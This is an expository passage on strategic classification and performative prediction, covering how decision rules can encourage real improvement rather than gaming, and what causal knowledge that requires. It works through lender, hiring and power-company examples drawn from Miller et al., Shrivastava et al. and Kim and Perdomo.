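The lender needs the repayment probability at the original features of the borrower with extra cards, which an ordinary learner estimates. It also needs a probability for the borrower who pays off her debts, but old records may not contain it. Let r(x, x') be the probability that someone who changes their features from x to x' will repay. Old records cover only people who changed nothing, so they give r(x, x), which is ℓ(x) in the earlier bank example. If every change is fake, r(x, x') equals ℓ(x), which is the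 fixed-label assumption behind the 2Mε bound. If people who move to x' become just like those already there, r(x, x') equals ℓ(x').

Suppose a lender's past records show that 60% of borrowers with high debts repay their loans and 90% of those with low debts do. The lender can't tell from these records how a borrower's chance of repaying would change if she paid off her high debts. If large monthly payments were pushing people into default, her chance rises to 90%. If careful habits explain both the low debts and the repayment, it stays at 60%. It could also fall if she borrowed from a relative to clear the debts.

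A robust learner with the same records would have the same problem. If the lender knew r(x, x'), it could work out where each person would move under a given rule and look up the resulting probability. The rule's value would be linear in r, so separation would again lose nothing, although r is harder to learn.

### Which way the arrow points

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who find this out will contribute more. Whether this makes them better engineers depends on whether contributing builds skill or skilled people simply contribute more.

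Suppose contributions and skill are each measured on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. One more unit of contributions raises skill by 0.6 on average if contributing builds skill, but has no effect on skill if skill is what leads people to contribute. If the scores are normally distributed, we can't distinguish these two cases, however much data we have on past applicants.

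Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f encourages as

I(f) = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before.

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and otherwise it counts as encouraging gaming. The gaming label is broad, since it also covers a rule that nobody responds to.

One might expect a rule to encourage improvement only if it uses features that affect the outcome. Miller and colleagues show that this is wrong. Suppose practice builds skill, skill shows up in a test score, and applicants can also raise the score by memorising answers. The company rewards only the score. If an applicant changes her practice by a and her score by b, she pays

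½ · (1.25a² − ab + b²).

Because of the middle term, practising makes a higher score easier to reach. When each extra point is worth 1 to her, her best response is to raise her score by 1.25 and her practice by 0.5, which raises her skill by 0.5. If the middle term were +ab, perhaps because memorising leaves less time for practice, she would raise her score by the same amount but practise less, and her skill would fall by 0.5. So the company has to know both what causes skill and how hard each change is to make.

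### Finding a good rule reveals the arrows

Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for finding rules that encourage improvement would also solve a problem in causal discovery. This suggests that a company can't, in general, find such a rule without learning something about what causes what.

A hypothetical solver takes the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, along with people's costs, and either returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Someone who knows which variables in a graph are directly linked, but not which way the arrows point, could use this solver to find the direction of every arrow.

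One call to the solver is enough to determine the direction of each link. For a link between A and B, the proof treats B as the outcome, lets people change A at no cost, and makes every other change too costly. If the arrow runs from B to A, changing A can't affect B, because the graph has no loops. No rule can then encourage improvement, so the solver reports failure. If the arrow runs from A to B, some change to A raises B on average. A rule can then compute the best value of A for each person and accept only people who adopt it. (The proof gives the rule a separate copy of A's original value, so that the value it requires doesn't shift when people change A.) Because such a rule exists, the solver must return one that works.

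Data on people's past behavior generally can't determine these directions, so a solver that always succeeds must get causal knowledge from somewhere else, such as an experiment or a built-in assumption.

The proof assumes that whenever A affects B, some change to A raises the average of B. This assumption holds in a large family of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, but it can fail if A affects only how much B varies. Miller and colleagues add that their results are "not hardness results per se", since a company that can run experiments may find the causal directions quite easily. The theorem also concerns a method that works for any outcome and any costs, so a company could still find a good rule by luck, or know enough about one feature to encourage improvement without understanding the rest.

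Assuming a convenient cost function doesn't remove the need to know which features affect the outcome. Raising the threshold was optimal for the bank when costs were outcome-monotonic, meaning that looking more creditworthy always cost more. In the causal version of this condition, a change costs nothing exactly when it doesn't improve the expected outcome, so anyone who can write down such a cost function already knows which features affect the outcome. In a linear example with n causal features and m others, 2(n + m) checks of the cost of raising and lowering each feature are enough to identify the causal ones and whether each raises or lowers the expected outcome.

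Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, include causal structure in the learning problem. Their model divides variables into those that affect the outcome, those only correlated with it, and those nobody observes. Their learning algorithm has to account for how people change their features in response to the classifier and how the outcome changes as a result.

### Recomputing the labels for each rule

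Shrivastava and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that r(x, x') = ℓ(x'), so a person who changes their features from x to x' has the same chance of a good outcome as people who already had x'. They also assume that ℓ rises with a weighted sum of the features and that each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to change. These last two assumptions are the conditions under which moving the threshold was optimal against pure gaming.

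A learner still faces a practical problem, because the outcomes after people respond depend on a rule that no one has used yet. If the true ℓ is available, the learner can recompute the old labels for each candidate rule. It works out where the rule would lead each person to move. Someone who had a good outcome keeps it. Someone who had a bad outcome now has a good one with probability

(ℓ(x') − ℓ(x)) / (1 − ℓ(x)).

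The division is needed because the learner already knows that this person had a bad outcome. Among everyone who started at x, the share of good outcomes is exactly ℓ(x').

Suppose a borrower defaulted, and her features gave her a 40% chance of repaying. If a rule leads her to raise that chance to 55%, the learner changes her label to repayment with probability 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. If a stricter rule leads her to raise it to 70%, the probability is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The learner draws one random number between 0 and 1 for her and uses it for every rule. A draw of 0.4 is above 0.25 but below 0.5, so she still defaults under the lenient rule and repays under the strict one. If the learner drew a new number for each rule, some of the infinitely many candidate rules would look good just by luck.

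The learner then picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the labels recomputed for that rule. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the data needed to get close to the best linear rule grows only in proportion to the number of features.

### When the probability is an estimate

In practice the learner has to estimate ℓ. Shrivastava and colleagues fit the estimate on a separate part of the data and use it to compute the chance that each label changes. They then train the rule on a smoother measure of error, and include in each update the effect of the weights on the labels themselves. Their guarantee limits the rule's true error to its training loss, plus terms that shrink with more data, plus

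4Cε.

Here, no one's score can be more than C from the threshold, and ε is the largest error in the estimate at any features people could present. If C is 5, an ε of 0.01 adds 20 percentage points to the limit. The theorem also doesn't show that the rule is close to the best one.

The 2Mε bound depended only on the estimate's average error over people's true features. Here the estimate must also be right at combinations of features that nobody in the old data had. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that it will be, given enough data that vary in every direction, if the assumed form of ℓ holds everywhere. They acknowledge that data from before the rule was introduced can't test this assumption. Such data also can't show whether people who change their features really become like the people who already had those features. The method avoids sorting features into causal and non-causal ones by treating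 the old correlation as causal, but Miller and colleagues say a decision-maker has to establish that it is. Shrivastava and colleagues leave causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.

Their 2026 experiments simulated both the responses and the outcomes. One task used American census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. After people responded, an ordinary support vector machine had an error of 40.6%, a variant of SERM that accounted for gaming but not improvement had 19.5%, and the new method had 6.4%. On another income dataset, the SERM variant had a slightly lower error than the new method, 15.5% compared with 15.8%.

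The setup of these comparisons favours the new method. Its training labels came from the same estimated probabilities that later generated the simulated outcomes, while the SERM variant was trained with a different cost function from the one in the simulation. The three features in the census data were age, working hours and education, and the model's cost function treats all three, including age, as features people can raise. The estimated probabilities were also too high for people over 60 and people working more than 60 hours a week, and people trying to raise their age or hours would move into those ranges.

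### A threshold for either case

Shrivastava and colleagues recommend that a lender use the threshold that is best against pure gaming if it can't estimate what happens after people respond. They prove that this threshold does at least as well as the ordinary one when people really improve, under the same assumptions about ℓ and costs.

In the earlier bank example, applicants could raise their repayment probability by up to 0.25, so the ordinary threshold was 0.5 and the threshold that accounted for gaming was 0.75. Suppose the applicants' original probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

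| Threshold | Error if all changes are fake | Error if all changes are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 22% |

The higher threshold does better in both columns. When changes are real, it leads applicants who started between 0.5 and 0.75 to raise their probability to 0.75, so the bank is right about them three-quarters of the time. With the lower threshold, the applicants who move end up at 0.5, so the bank is right about them only half the time.

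The error is linear in the repayment probability, so the higher threshold also gives a lower error if everyone achieves the same fraction of the improvement that their new features suggest. A bank can then keep its ordinary model and raise only the threshold, without knowing how much of the improvement is real. This argument doesn't cover changes that make people less likely to repay.

Both thresholds produce the same total improvement in this example, because each leads a quarter of applicants to raise their probability of repaying by an average of 0.125. Under the lower threshold, the applicants who improve were less likely to repay to begin with, which a lender with a social purpose might prefer. The best rule therefore depends on the lender's objective as well as on the model.

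### One predictor for several objectives

In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo study when a decision-maker can train one model and choose the objective later, which would avoid wasteful retraining for every new objective. They assume that decisions affect outcomes but not features. For example, a school district may use a model to find students who are unlikely to graduate and then help them. The help changes their chances of graduating but not their past test scores. If the help works, the original predictions will look wrong.

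The true probability of an outcome now depends on the person and the decision, so they write it as p*(x, d), where d is the decision. Since p* may be far too complicated to learn, Kim and Perdomo ask for less. They start with a set of objectives, each expressed as a loss L, and a set H of decision rules to compete with. A model p̃(x, d) is a performative omnipredictor if, for every L in the set, choosing the decision that looks best under p̃ gives an average loss of at most

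min_{h in H} (average loss of h) + ε.

Each average uses the outcomes that would follow from that rule's own decisions. The same model has to serve all the objectives, even when they conflict.

Suppose a power company sends each household one of two messages and wants to predict whether the household will charge its car that night. Half the households commute and half work from home.

| Household | Charges after message A | Charges after message B |
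|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 80% | 20% |
| Home worker | 20% | 80% |

On windy nights the company has spare power and wants cars to charge, so it sends message A to commuters and message B to home workers, and 80% of households charge. When power is short, it swaps the messages, and 20% charge. The company can use the same model for both objectives without retraining it, because the model contains the probability of charging for each of the four combinations of household type and message. The numbers follow an example from Kim and Perdomo, in which the probability is 1/2 plus or minus a fixed amount, depending on whether the person and the decision match.

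An ordinary learner can miss this pattern. If the company sends messages at random and fits a logistic regression that adds an effect for household type to an effect for the message, both effects come out as zero, because each message works on half of the households and backfires on the other half. The model predicts 50% for everyone, so it can't help with either objective. Adding a term for the combination of household and message fixes this example, but with many features the company wouldn't know which combinations to add.

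Kim and Perdomo's training procedure checks for such failures. For each objective and each rule, whether the rule is in H or recommended by the model, it compares the average loss that the model predicts with the actual loss. The 50% model fails this test because the rule for windy nights leads 80% of households to charge. The procedure corrects the predictions that failed and tests again, and it needs at most on the order of 1/ε² corrections.

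A model that passes every test to within ε is an omnipredictor. The rule chosen using its predictions has a loss at most 2ε higher than that of the best rule in H, by the same argument as for the 2Mε bound.

An ordinary supervised learner can search for the failures, so this is another way to reuse a learner unchanged. The resulting model can be fairly simple even when p* is not, because it only has to predict average losses correctly under the rules that matter. But the procedure needs data with randomly assigned decisions. A power company can easily send messages at random, while a lender that grants loans at random will lose money. Kim and Perdomo leave learning from ordinary records as an open question.

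### Why altered features are not covered

Kim and Perdomo say that their setting doesn't capture strategic classification. Their guarantee can be extended to some changes in the population, such as an increase in the number of commuters, but only if the company's decisions didn't cause the change.

Suppose the power company relies on households to report their own type, and later adds a discount to message A. On windy nights, home workers now claim to be commuters, everyone gets message A, and only 50% of households charge instead of the predicted 80%. This behavior didn't appear in the original data because the company was sending messages at random, so a household's answer had no effect on which message it got and no one had a reason to lie.

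In principle, the company could treat each complete rule as a single decision and test rules at random on different households. There are only four rules with two types and two messages, but 30 yes-or-no features produce about a billion kinds of household, and the number of rules is two to the power of a billion. The amount of data required by Kim and Perdomo's theorem grows with the number of possible decisions, so its guarantee would be useless with this many rules.
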